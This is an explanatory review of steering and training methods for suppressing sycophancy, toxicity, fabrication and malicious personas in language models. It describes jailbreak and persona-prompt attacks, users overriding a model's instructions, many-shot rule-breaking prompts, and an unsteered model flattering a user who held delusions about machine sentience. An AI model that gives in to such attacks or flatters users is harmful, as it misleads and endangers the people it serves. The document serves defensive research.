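# Suppressing undesired behaviours in language models: steering whole layers compared with targeting attention heads

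## What are layers and attention heads, and what does it mean to steer them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. To do this, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. Developers who want to change a model's behaviour usually reword its instructions or retrain it on better examples. Representation control instead changes the activations, either by altering them while the model runs, which is called steering, or by training the model to produce different ones.

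The two main ways to make such a change are to alter the whole vector that passes from one layer of the network to the next, or to look for the few attention heads that carry the behaviour and alter only those. Finding the heads takes extra work, but researchers hope that altering only them will disturb the model's other behaviour less. Most direct comparisons date from 2026 and concern open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Steering requires access to the activations, so outsiders cannot steer a model that a company offers only through a website.

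### Layers and heads

The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of this size, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream itself does no processing, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream holds from hundreds of numbers per token in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

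Each layer makes two additions. If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention sub-layer moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small conventional neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. This description omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that doesn't affect the argument.

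An attention sub-layer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and to every earlier one, and forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams. The result is a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, much too short to add to the stream directly. So each head has its own output matrix, a grid of learned numbers that converts the short vector into one of the stream's full width. With o₁ for the first head's short vector and W₁ for its output matrix, a layer with n heads computes

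attention(h) = o₁W₁ + o₂W₂ + … + oₙWₙ

Textbooks often stack all the short vectors into one long vector and multiply it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the sum above, because the large matrix can be split into one block per head. Suppose the stream has four numbers per token and the layer has two heads. The first head's matrix might turn its vector (1, 2) into (1, 2, 0, 1), and the second head's might turn (3, 0) into (0, 0, 3, 0). The sub-layer then adds (1, 2, 3, 1) to the stream. If the second head is silenced, the sub-layer adds (1, 2, 0, 1), which is the first head's contribution, unchanged. This independence is why it makes sense to talk about changing one head and leaving its neighbours alone. It holds only within the layer, because every later layer takes in the altered stream.

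We also have reason to suspect attention heads in a case like flattery, because the user's opinion is in the tokens of the question and can influence the tokens of the answer only if heads carry it there. The heads don't necessarily produce the flattering answer alone, since the MLP blocks then transform the information the heads carry.

### Steering vectors

To steer a model, researchers need a vector that represents the behaviour. They usually compute it as a difference of means. They run the model on examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't, record the activations at the same place each time, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

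v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Take activations of only three numbers. Two flattering answers give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two frank answers give (1, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 1), with mean (1, 2, 1). The steering vector is therefore (2, −1, 0). The third number varied between the flattering answers, but its average is the same in both groups, so it drops out. Steering then means adding a multiple of v to the activation on some new text:

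steered h = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour. (One can also remove or cap the component of h along v.) If the new activation is (3, 0, 5), a strength of −1 turns it into (1, 1, 5). A strength of −4 gives (−5, 4, 5), whose first two numbers are outside the range the four examples produced. Later layers would then receive an input quite unlike their usual ones, so the text may well get worse.

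Whole-layer steering uses a steering vector v as wide as the residual stream, while head-level steering applies the same arithmetic to a single head's shorter vector, before the output matrix multiplies it.

Most of this work dates from 2023. In June, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered a small selection of attention heads toward truthful answers. This raised a combined score for truth and informativeness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. In August, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. For example, subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and adding the result to the residual stream makes the model's continuations affectionate. In October, *Representation Engineering* (Zou,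 Phan and colleagues, 2023) took a broader approach, studying the representations of whole layers and separating reading a concept from controlling it. It found most of its directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the line along which a set of vectors varies most, and listed the difference of means as an alternative. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) then replaced activation addition's single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs to average out the noise.

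Li and colleagues had already compared the difference of means with other directions, each at its best strength. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the combined score was 30.5 percent without steering, 31.2 percent with a random direction, 34.8 percent with the direction learned by a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations), and 42.3 percent with the difference of means.

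The recipe doesn't specify what to use as examples. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, each run twice with only the final answer letter changed, so that whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. The sycophancy vector in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) comes from 100 questions in which the user states a false belief, each with one answer that endorses the belief and another that corrects it. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues asked the model 20 questions under five pairs of opposed instructions and averaged the activations over all the tokens of the 200 responses. The choice of examples matters because a difference of means picks up everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the flattering answers also happen to be longer or more cheerful, v will partly represent length and cheerfulness.

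### Is a behaviour a direction?

All of this assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that more of the behaviour means moving further in that direction, whatever the text is about. This is best treated as a working assumption. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, trace the early steering methods to it and list later ones that drop it.

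There are decent reasons to hold this view. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream through linear maps, ignoring the normalisation step, and a linear map can easily pick out a direction. Probes give more specific evidence. Li and colleagues trained one on the output of a single head in LLaMA-7B, and it told true answers from false ones with 83.3 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. However, a probe shows only that the activations and the behaviour are correlated, and Zou and colleagues ask for an intervention before anyone claims a cause. Subtracting a vector and finding that the behaviour becomes rarer is such an intervention.

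But some behaviours involve more than one direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe on the same head, forcing its direction to be at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance, so truthfulness there takes up more than one dimension. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates giving way on facts from giving way on opinions and computes a vector for each. In Gemma-3-12B, either vector controlled both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector shifted the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector shifted it by only 19, so the effect of a sycophancy vector in that model depends on which kind of example it was computed from.

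### The behaviours in question

"Undesired" means undesired by whoever deploys the model, and most of the research concerns four cases.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert for all meals. The model called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it. Researchers measure sycophancy differently. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that become wrong after the user objects, while Izawa and colleagues look for a general manner of praise and agreement, so a model could easily improve on one measure but not the other.

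Toxicity covers insults, threats and other abusive text. Turner and colleagues had models continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier.

Fabrication, which most papers call hallucination, means inventing plausible facts or details to cover a gap in knowledge. The TruthfulQA benchmark often comes up in discussions of fabrication, but its 817 questions mostly test whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, which it can do without inventing anything.

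The malicious persona, called "evil" in the papers, is a character that tries to harm and manipulate people and enjoys their pain. Ordinary chat models seldom behave like this unprompted, so Izawa and colleagues instruct the model to show malice and then subtract the vector to see whether the malice goes away. Success in that test shows that steering can cancel an instruction, but malice learned in training might be harder or easier to remove.

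### How researchers score the result

Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to give each response two scores from 0 to 100. The trait score measures how strongly the response shows the behaviour, and the coherence score measures how clear and sensible the text is. They found the judge's scores consistent with human ratings.

The trait score alone would be close to useless, because a model that produces gibberish would count as non-sycophantic. Li and colleagues had the same problem with truthfulness, since a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never says anything false. They therefore used a combined score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

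Perplexity and MMLU are older measures of damage that remain common. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Researchers usually feed the steered model's output to an unsteered model and treat a rise in perplexity as a loss of fluency. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, average toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but their disfluency measure rose from 8.9 to 13.8. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which researchers use to check that steering hasn't damaged a model's other abilities.

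Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores changed by no more than half a percent for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's free text had already become incoherent. Perplexity did not reliably track this breakdown either. MMLU may miss it partly because a multiple-choice answer is often a single letter, while errors can build up over a paragraph. Text that repeats one phrase over and over can also have low perplexity because it is so predictable.

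The newer comparisons rely heavily on the coherence score, which is flawed for one of the four behaviours, fabrication, because its criteria include the absence of hallucinations. A response full of invented facts can therefore score high for fabrication and also lose marks for coherence, so a method that suppresses fabrication may score better on coherence for that reason alone.

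## How is a behaviour suppressed by steering a whole layer?

Suppose a developer wants a chat model to flatter its users less, and has computed a difference-of-means vector from flattering and frank answers. The developer then picks a layer and a steering strength, changes the residual stream at that layer whenever the model runs, and tests the result on questions not used in the earlier steps. The model's weights stay the same, so the developer can switch the steering off at any time. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on a single GPU.

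### Getting the direction

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, automate the work of collecting examples for each new behaviour. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the developer only has to describe a trait in ordinary language. The method derives a vector from that description, and subtracting the vector suppresses the trait in a finished model. This is useful because later fine-tuning can introduce unintended behaviour.

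The developer also has to choose the tokens at which to record activations. They could average over a whole flattering answer, or use only the token just before the model agrees. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared such choices on several tasks and found that the success of steering depends strongly on them. Activations from the point where the model is about to do something worked better than activations chosen because the behaviour is visible in the text. This suggests using the token just before the agreement, although the best position may well differ between behaviours.

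### Subtraction, projection and capping

Let h be the residual stream for one token and v the steering vector, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·v (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) is the component of h along v. If the behaviour really is a direction, this component measures how much of the behaviour the activation contains. There are three common ways to reduce it:

subtraction: steered h = h − cv

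projection: steered h = h − (h·v)v

capping: steered h = h − max(h·v − τ, 0)v

Subtraction takes the same amount c from every token, which is the same as steering with a strength of −c. Projection removes the whole component. Capping removes only the part that exceeds a limit τ. As an example, let v = (1, 0, 0), so that the component is the first number, with c = 2 and τ = 4.

| Activation | Subtract 2 | Project | Cap at 4 |
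|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (4, 2, 1) |
| (1, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |

Suppose a flattering answer has activations (5, 2, 1) and a frank one has (1, 2, 1). Subtraction reduces the flattery, but it also lowers the frank answer's first number from 1 to −1. The frank answer needed no correction, and the model might now contradict the user for no reason or write worse text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of adding a fixed vector. The method makes the same change however much of the behaviour is already present, so the steering strength alone doesn't determine how the model will behave.

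Projection requires no choice of strength, but it always sets the component to zero, which may be the wrong amount. If frank answers normally have a component of about 1, projection alters them too. It can even move an activation slightly towards flattery, as when (−1, 2, 1) becomes (0, 2, 1). *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a one-sided projection that removes the component only when it is positive. This is the same as a cap with τ = 0 in the notation above.

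Capping leaves ordinary activations unchanged if the limit is well chosen. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set their limit by recording 912,000 responses, some with the model acting as an ordinary assistant and others with it playing a character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the component as limits, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. Their vector points towards the behaviour they want, so they use a floor instead of a ceiling, which means replacing max with min in the formula. A floor of 4 would change (1, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1) and leave (5, 2, 1) unchanged.

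*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found, however, that limits computed from English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, the cap will alter ordinary answers.

### Conditional steering

Capping is a simple form of conditional steering, in which the intervention depends on what the model is currently processing. In capping, the component along v determines both whether the activation changes and by how much. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), separates these two decisions by using a second vector to represent the context in which steering should happen. As *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the current activation and this condition vector (their dot product after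 scaling both to length 1) and adds the behaviour vector only if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

For example, a developer could compute a condition vector from prompts in which the user states an opinion, and subtract the sycophancy vector only for such prompts. The model would then answer most programming questions, such as how to sort a list, without steering.

CAST checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, CAST steers every token of the answer. This suits behaviours that are predictable from the prompt. But a model may start inventing facts halfway through its answer to a harmless question, which a check on the prompt would probably miss. The overshoot in the table can also recur within a steered answer, because CAST still steers every token by the same fixed amount.

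Other methods check the condition for each token, and *GAPS* (2026) goes further and checks each number in the activation separately. It changes a number only if the current value is more typical of the undesired examples than of the desired ones. More selective methods have more settings to get wrong, and *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* warns that its method's effectiveness is highly sensitive to such settings.

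### Choosing the layer

The early layers may not yet have computed anything that corresponds to flattery, and after the last few layers there is little computation left to influence. Panickssery and colleagues found that their contrasting examples began to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through Llama 2. When they took vectors from layer 13 of the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version and added them at other layers, the vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they worked even better, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The researchers suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by then.

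Researchers usually choose which layer to steer by testing them. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer with strengths of −1 and 1 and looked for the largest effect on 50 questions per behaviour. The best layer was 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. They ran this sweep on their test questions, so a layer that did well on them by chance would look better than it is.

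In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used separate sets of questions for sycophancy, with 900 to compute the vector, 300 to choose the layer and 300 for the final test. To choose the layer, he first tried strengths of −1 and +1 at every layer and found the one where the two results differed most. He then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and the four on either side of it. For each of these nine layers, he added the largest increase in the behaviour from any positive strength to the largest decrease from any negative one, and he picked the layer with the highest total. In a model with 32 layers, this takes about 145 runs through the validation questions, compared with 288 for trying every strength at every layer.

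The chosen layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2 7B, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B and 13 to 15 in Mistral 7B, all of which have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28, they were 17 to 19. The useful layers span a narrow range that differs between models, so a developer can't simply copy a layer number from one model to another. The method seems to generalise well to new questions of the same type. Across 109 steering settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, where 1 would be a complete switch from one answer to the other.

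When layers are ranked by the sum, one that is very good at amplifying sycophancy can rank above one that is slightly better at suppressing it. If the only goal is suppression, it is probably better to compare the decreases alone.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) propose a rule for choosing layers without trial steering. They compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the one that is most similar, on average, to all the others. At each layer they then take the mean activation of each group of examples and compute its component along this common direction. They steer only at layers where one component is positive and the other negative. A layer with components of 1.5 and −1 would qualify, for instance, while one with 0.2 and 0.1 would not. In Qwen2.5 7B, both groups stayed near zero in the early layers, and the opposite signs appeared from the middle layers on.

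The rule is quick, but it depends on where zero lies. The flattering and frank activations in the table have components of 5 and 1, which are far apart but both positive, so the rule would skip that layer. Dang and Ngo rotate the activation instead of subtracting from it, and they study refusals in their experiments, so we can't tell how well the rule would choose layers for subtracting a sycophancy vector.

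Capping seems to need several layers at once. Lu and colleagues report that capping a single layer wasn't enough to be useful. They don't explain why, but perhaps later layers can rebuild a component that a single cap has reduced. Lu and colleagues tried blocks of different widths at different depths and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, much later than the layers Raj chose for subtraction.

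### Choosing the strength

A strength of 2 can't be interpreted by itself, because the size of the residual stream varies with depth and from model to model. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. If the stream has an average length of 100 and the added vector a length of 20, the relative strength is 0.2. This variation also casts some doubt on sweeps that use one fixed strength for all layers, since a layer may look bad only because it needed a different strength. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this about their own sweep.

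Suitable steering strengths can differ greatly between models. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, used strengths of up to 5,000 on Gemma 2 27B but only up to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller. At 500, some of their vectors made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" over and over. They chose each strength using one half of the questions and tested mostly on the other half. Raj instead picks the strength that has the largest effect while keeping losses on three capability tests within a set limit. If no strength stays within the limit, he leaves the model unsteered.

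### How much suppression it achieves

The early results were modest. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer showing the behaviour. Subtracting the behaviour's vector lowered this probability from 0.54 to 0.42 for fabrication and from 0.63 to 0.56 for sycophancy. However, adding the sycophancy vector also lowered it, to 0.60, so some of the decrease may have come from disrupting the model generally. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) against the behaviour lowered the probability less than subtraction did, to 0.47 for fabrication and 0.60 for sycophancy.

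GPT-4 also rated open-ended answers from the 7-billion-parameter model on a ten-point scale. Subtraction reduced the fabrication score from 3.28 to 2.60 and the sycophancy score from 0.58 to 0.26. The sycophancy score fell by more than half, but the unsteered model was hardly sycophantic on these questions.

Raj gives a better test of sycophancy. He steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which came from a steered model. Subtracting the vector lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77. The method failed for fabrication, where the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he added or subtracted the vector. The same vectors mostly had the intended effect on two-option questions from TruthfulQA, but picking the true answer out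 of two is easier than writing a paragraph without inventing anything, so success on the first task may not predict success on the second. Nobody checked the judge's ratings against human ones, and the rise of 0.22 is small, but these results give little reason to think the vector suppresses fabrication in free text.

Persona vectors look more successful on this behaviour. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the original method unchanged to Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They subtracted the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from a single layer while the models wrote their answers, and raised the strength from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The trait scores fell below 6 percent on every model. Coherence stayed above 89 percent except with the hallucination vector in Llama, where it dropped to 40 percent at the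 highest strength.

Before steering, the trait scores ranged from 4 to 34 percent across models and traits, so in at least one case there was almost nothing to remove. The results show that subtraction can remove a mild tendency, but a model that fabricates most of the time would be a harder test. Each result also comes from a single run. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues scaled up the layer numbers used for the 7-billion-parameter model instead of sweeping the layers, so a better layer may exist.

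In the models Raj tested, the effect of steering depends on the vector's direction, not just its size. Raj compared his vectors with random ones of equal length, and with vectors computed after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as the behaviour. Both had average effects close to zero, against 0.124 for the real vectors.

Kelkar and colleagues found less clear results in larger models. Their questions come from a survey of philosophers. The user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The main measure is the log-probability of the matching answer minus that of the other. In Gemma, random vectors at the strength used for the best vectors reduced this difference by only 0.15 on average. In Qwen, they reduced it by 0.76 and their effect varied a lot, so part of the apparent suppression in that model may be a general effect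 of disturbing it.

The same experiment shows that a vector can reduce sycophancy without being computed from examples of it. Kelkar and colleagues took vectors for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, each computed as the difference between the model playing the role and the model behaving normally. On average, these three achieved 68 percent of a purpose-built sycophancy vector's reduction in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen. Yet they were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. So more than one direction reduces sycophancy, and a successful subtraction doesn't prove that the vector shows where the model represents the behaviour.

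The effects on actual choices were moderate. Gemma agreed with the user on 59.7 percent of the questions before steering. The Skeptic vector reduced this by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the purpose-built vector, which reduced it by 8.9. A broken model that picks answers at random would agree about half the time, so researchers also have to check the text the steered model writes. Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones to test whether steering had merely made it contrary. With the Skeptic or the Judge vector, it still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small and an AI reviewer graded the answers.

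### Compared with simply telling the model

A developer could also suppress a behaviour by writing an instruction. Wu and colleagues compared instructions with steering on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They learned the steering vectors by gradient descent, without changing the models' weights, and then applied them with a negative strength. They mostly tried to suppress topics, such as terms related to apple trees, so the results may not carry over to something as diffuse as flattery. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on the absence of the topic, on following the user's request and on fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

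The instruction scored higher than the best steering vector in both models, with 1.297 against 1.035 in Gemma 3 12B and 1.258 against 1.031 in the 27-billion-parameter model. This differs from the result of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2, possibly because newer models follow instructions better. Panickssery and colleagues also note that a more carefully written prompt might have beaten their vectors.

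When the user tried to override the instruction, the order reversed and steering did better than prompting. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program can check. In the 12-billion-parameter model, an instruction placed before the user's message scored 0.427, an instruction after it 0.171, and the steering vector 0.870. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.275, 0.135 and 0.734. The larger, more capable model did worse with instructions because it was better at obeying the user's request to ignore them. The user can't countermand steering directly, because it isn't text, but a clever prompt could still shift the activations enough to offset it.

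In another attack, the user filled the prompt with many examples of the model breaking the rule. Here, steering suppressed the behaviour about as well as an instruction placed after the user's message, and much better than one placed before it. So steering seems most useful against users who want the behaviour, while a good instruction may be enough for cooperative users.

### Capping and use by developers

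Lu and colleagues applied capping to the broader problem of models slipping out of their role as helpful assistants. They had each model play 275 characters and averaged the activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the ordinary assistant minus the mean across the characters. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of this axis when the topic was coding, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness.

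Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts succeeded between 65.3 and 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 percent in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four capability tests, but more than a quarter of the attempts would still succeed. They also chose the layers and the limit by their results on these same prompts and tests, so the reduction may be slightly smaller on other prompts.

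They then replayed a few whole conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of machine sentience. The unsteered Qwen model encouraged this and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, the model answered the same messages cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The unsteered model's encouragement is close to sycophancy in the everyday sense, and a multiple-choice test would hardly detect it. But we can't judge from a few conversations how often capping helps.

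Three of the five people who wrote *The Assistant Axis* work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but the team ran its experiments on open models, none of them at the frontier, and turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. As of January 2026, the team listed putting such interventions into production as an open challenge.

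## How can training change a layer's representations to remove a behaviour?

A developer can train a model's weights until it produces the altered activations on its own, instead of steering it every time it runs. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make example answers more likely. Training on representations usually sets a target for the activations at chosen layers instead, and its loss (the number that training reduces) measures how far the activations are from that target.

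### Training towards a steered activation

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues proposed low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) as a faster version of steering with contrast vectors. A contrast vector is the difference between a model's activations on the same input under two opposed instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". Computing one for each input tailors the steering to that input, but needs more than three times the usual computation. LoRRA is faster because it computes contrast vectors only during training.

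Let h be the original model's activation at a target layer, d the contrast vector there, and ĥ the activation of the model in training. Then

target = h + αd

loss = ‖ĥ − target‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The loss is a sum over the target layers and covers only the tokens of the answer. Suppose a flattering answer has the activation (5, 2, 1) and the contrast vector towards frankness is (−0.8, 0, 0). With α = 5, the value Zou and colleagues used for truthfulness, the target is (1, 2, 1). If the model in training produces (2, 2, 1), the loss is 1.

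LoRRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to an existing weight matrix. In Llama 2 7B, a 4,096-by-4,096 attention matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536. Zou and colleagues attached adapters to the query weights, which help determine how much attention a head gives each token, and to the value weights, which help determine what information the head moves. They used every second layer from 10 to 18 in the 7-billion-parameter model, where later layers proved unstable, and every third layer from 10 to 37 in the 13-billion-parameter model. After training, the developer can merge the adapters into the original matrices, so the model runs at its normal speed.

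LoRRA raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from 31.0 to 42.3 percent in the smaller model and from 35.9 to 47.5 percent in the larger one. A fixed steering vector reached only 34.1 and 42.4 percent, and the slow contrast method reached 47.9 and 54.0. LoRRA therefore achieved about two thirds of the slow method's gain without adding computation when the model runs.

Zou and colleagues also tried to suppress power-seeking and immoral behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games. Over 30 games, LoRRA lowered the smaller model's power score from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game reward hardly changed. These reductions of 6 to 7 percent are modest, and both sets of results come from Llama 2 models, which are now old.

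### Circuit breakers and the retain loss

LoRRA needs a good activation to aim for. For content that a model should never produce, such as instructions for making a weapon, it may be enough to make the activations useless. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did this with two sets of training text, one harmful and one ordinary, and a separate loss for each:

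rerouting loss = max(cos(h, ĥ), 0), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖h − ĥ‖, on ordinary text

Here cos is the cosine similarity. The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the original one. If h is (3, 4, 0), leaving it unchanged gives a loss of 1, and turning it to (4, −3, 0) gives a loss of 0. Turning it further doesn't lower the loss, because of the max. The loss doesn't depend on the length of the new activation, and in practice the activations often became much longer.

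Training could lower the rerouting loss by scrambling the model's activations on every text, which would ruin the model. The retain loss prevents this by penalising any change to the activations on ordinary text. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. The weight on the rerouting loss falls from α to α/2 while the weight on the retain loss rises from 0 to α/2, so early steps mostly disrupt harmful activations and later steps do more to preserve the rest.

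The retain loss protects only what its examples cover. Zou and colleagues used general conversations and a set of prompts that test for exaggerated refusal. For Llama 3 8B, which already refused many harmful requests, they added examples of refusals. Without those examples, the model resisted attacks better but was less capable.

They applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters on all the linear maps in layers 0 to 20, including those in the MLP blocks. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. They then tested the models on harmful requests, both plain and combined with nine kinds of attack. The average success rate fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent in Mistral 7B. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, went from 8.05 to 8.00. The model also refused 6.2 percent of a sample of non-toxic requests, up from 2.2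 percent.

Much of this protection may be possible without changing the representations. Zou and colleagues trained a small probe on the same data and stopped the answer whenever the probe flagged a token as harmful. Across five of the test conditions, the probe reduced Llama's average from 32.6 to 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for circuit breakers. Both methods refused non-toxic requests at the same rate. However, the attackers in this test didn't know about the probe, and an attacker who did might do better against it.

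Outside tests soon found that some stronger attacks and some hand-written prompts still worked, which suggests that the original 2024 evaluation overestimated the protection. The capability results are also inconsistent. In tests for *AnchorRep* (2026), the published Llama 3 model with circuit breakers scored 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the unmodified model, but a model retrained from the official recipe scored 0.18 lower, and nobody has explained the gap. The judge, Llama 3 8B itself, is weak, but a developer who follows the recipe should probably expect a small loss.

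Results for "circuit breakers" don't always come from the same training procedure. For example, *BarrierSteer* (2026) applied the rerouting loss only at layer 20 in its comparison.

### Taking the target from the model itself

Circuit breakers depend heavily on the harmful and ordinary examples the developer supplies. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) describes a way to reduce this dependence in models whose safety training is weak or missing. The method prunes the model's most active abilities, such as reasoning, to expose the safety features that remain underneath, then trains the activations towards those features.

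Rerouting would also be a poor cure for flattery, because the user should still get a sensible answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found a more suitable target in the model's own response to a neutral question. Their activation consistency training (ACT) uses pairs of prompts, such as a plain question and the same question with the user's wrong opinion added. The loss is

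loss = average of ‖ĥ(question with opinion) − h(plain question)‖²

The average covers all layers and the shared tokens at the end of the two prompts. Training changes only the attention sub-layers. The method assumes that the model answers the plain question well, since otherwise the model would learn to be consistently wrong.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea with activation patching, copying activations from one run of the model into another. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the plain question's activations at every layer raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49 to 86 percent. Copying them at layer 20 alone raised it to only 65 percent, so the user's opinion evidently affects the answer through more than one layer. ACT at all layers reached 64 percent, well below the 86 percent from patching every layer. One likely reason is that ACT leaves the activations on the opinion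 unchanged, and later tokens can still attend to them.

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the plain questions. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable commercial model. Fine-tuning on answers worked much better against prompts designed to bypass refusals, which succeeded against Gemini 5.7 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 38.1 percent after ACT. But the fine-tuned model also responded to fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, 75.5 percent compared with 88.3 percent.

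Irpan and colleagues expected training on activations to be either too difficult or much more effective, but it was neither. When they fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on answers, its sycophancy fell even though its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore lose a behaviour without its activations moving closer to the supposedly good ones, which weakens the case for choosing a target in activation space.

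### Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning

The data a developer wants to use for fine-tuning can also teach the model a bad habit. For instance, a set of medical answers might be accurate but full of flattery. To keep the model from learning to flatter, preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, adds the flattery vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

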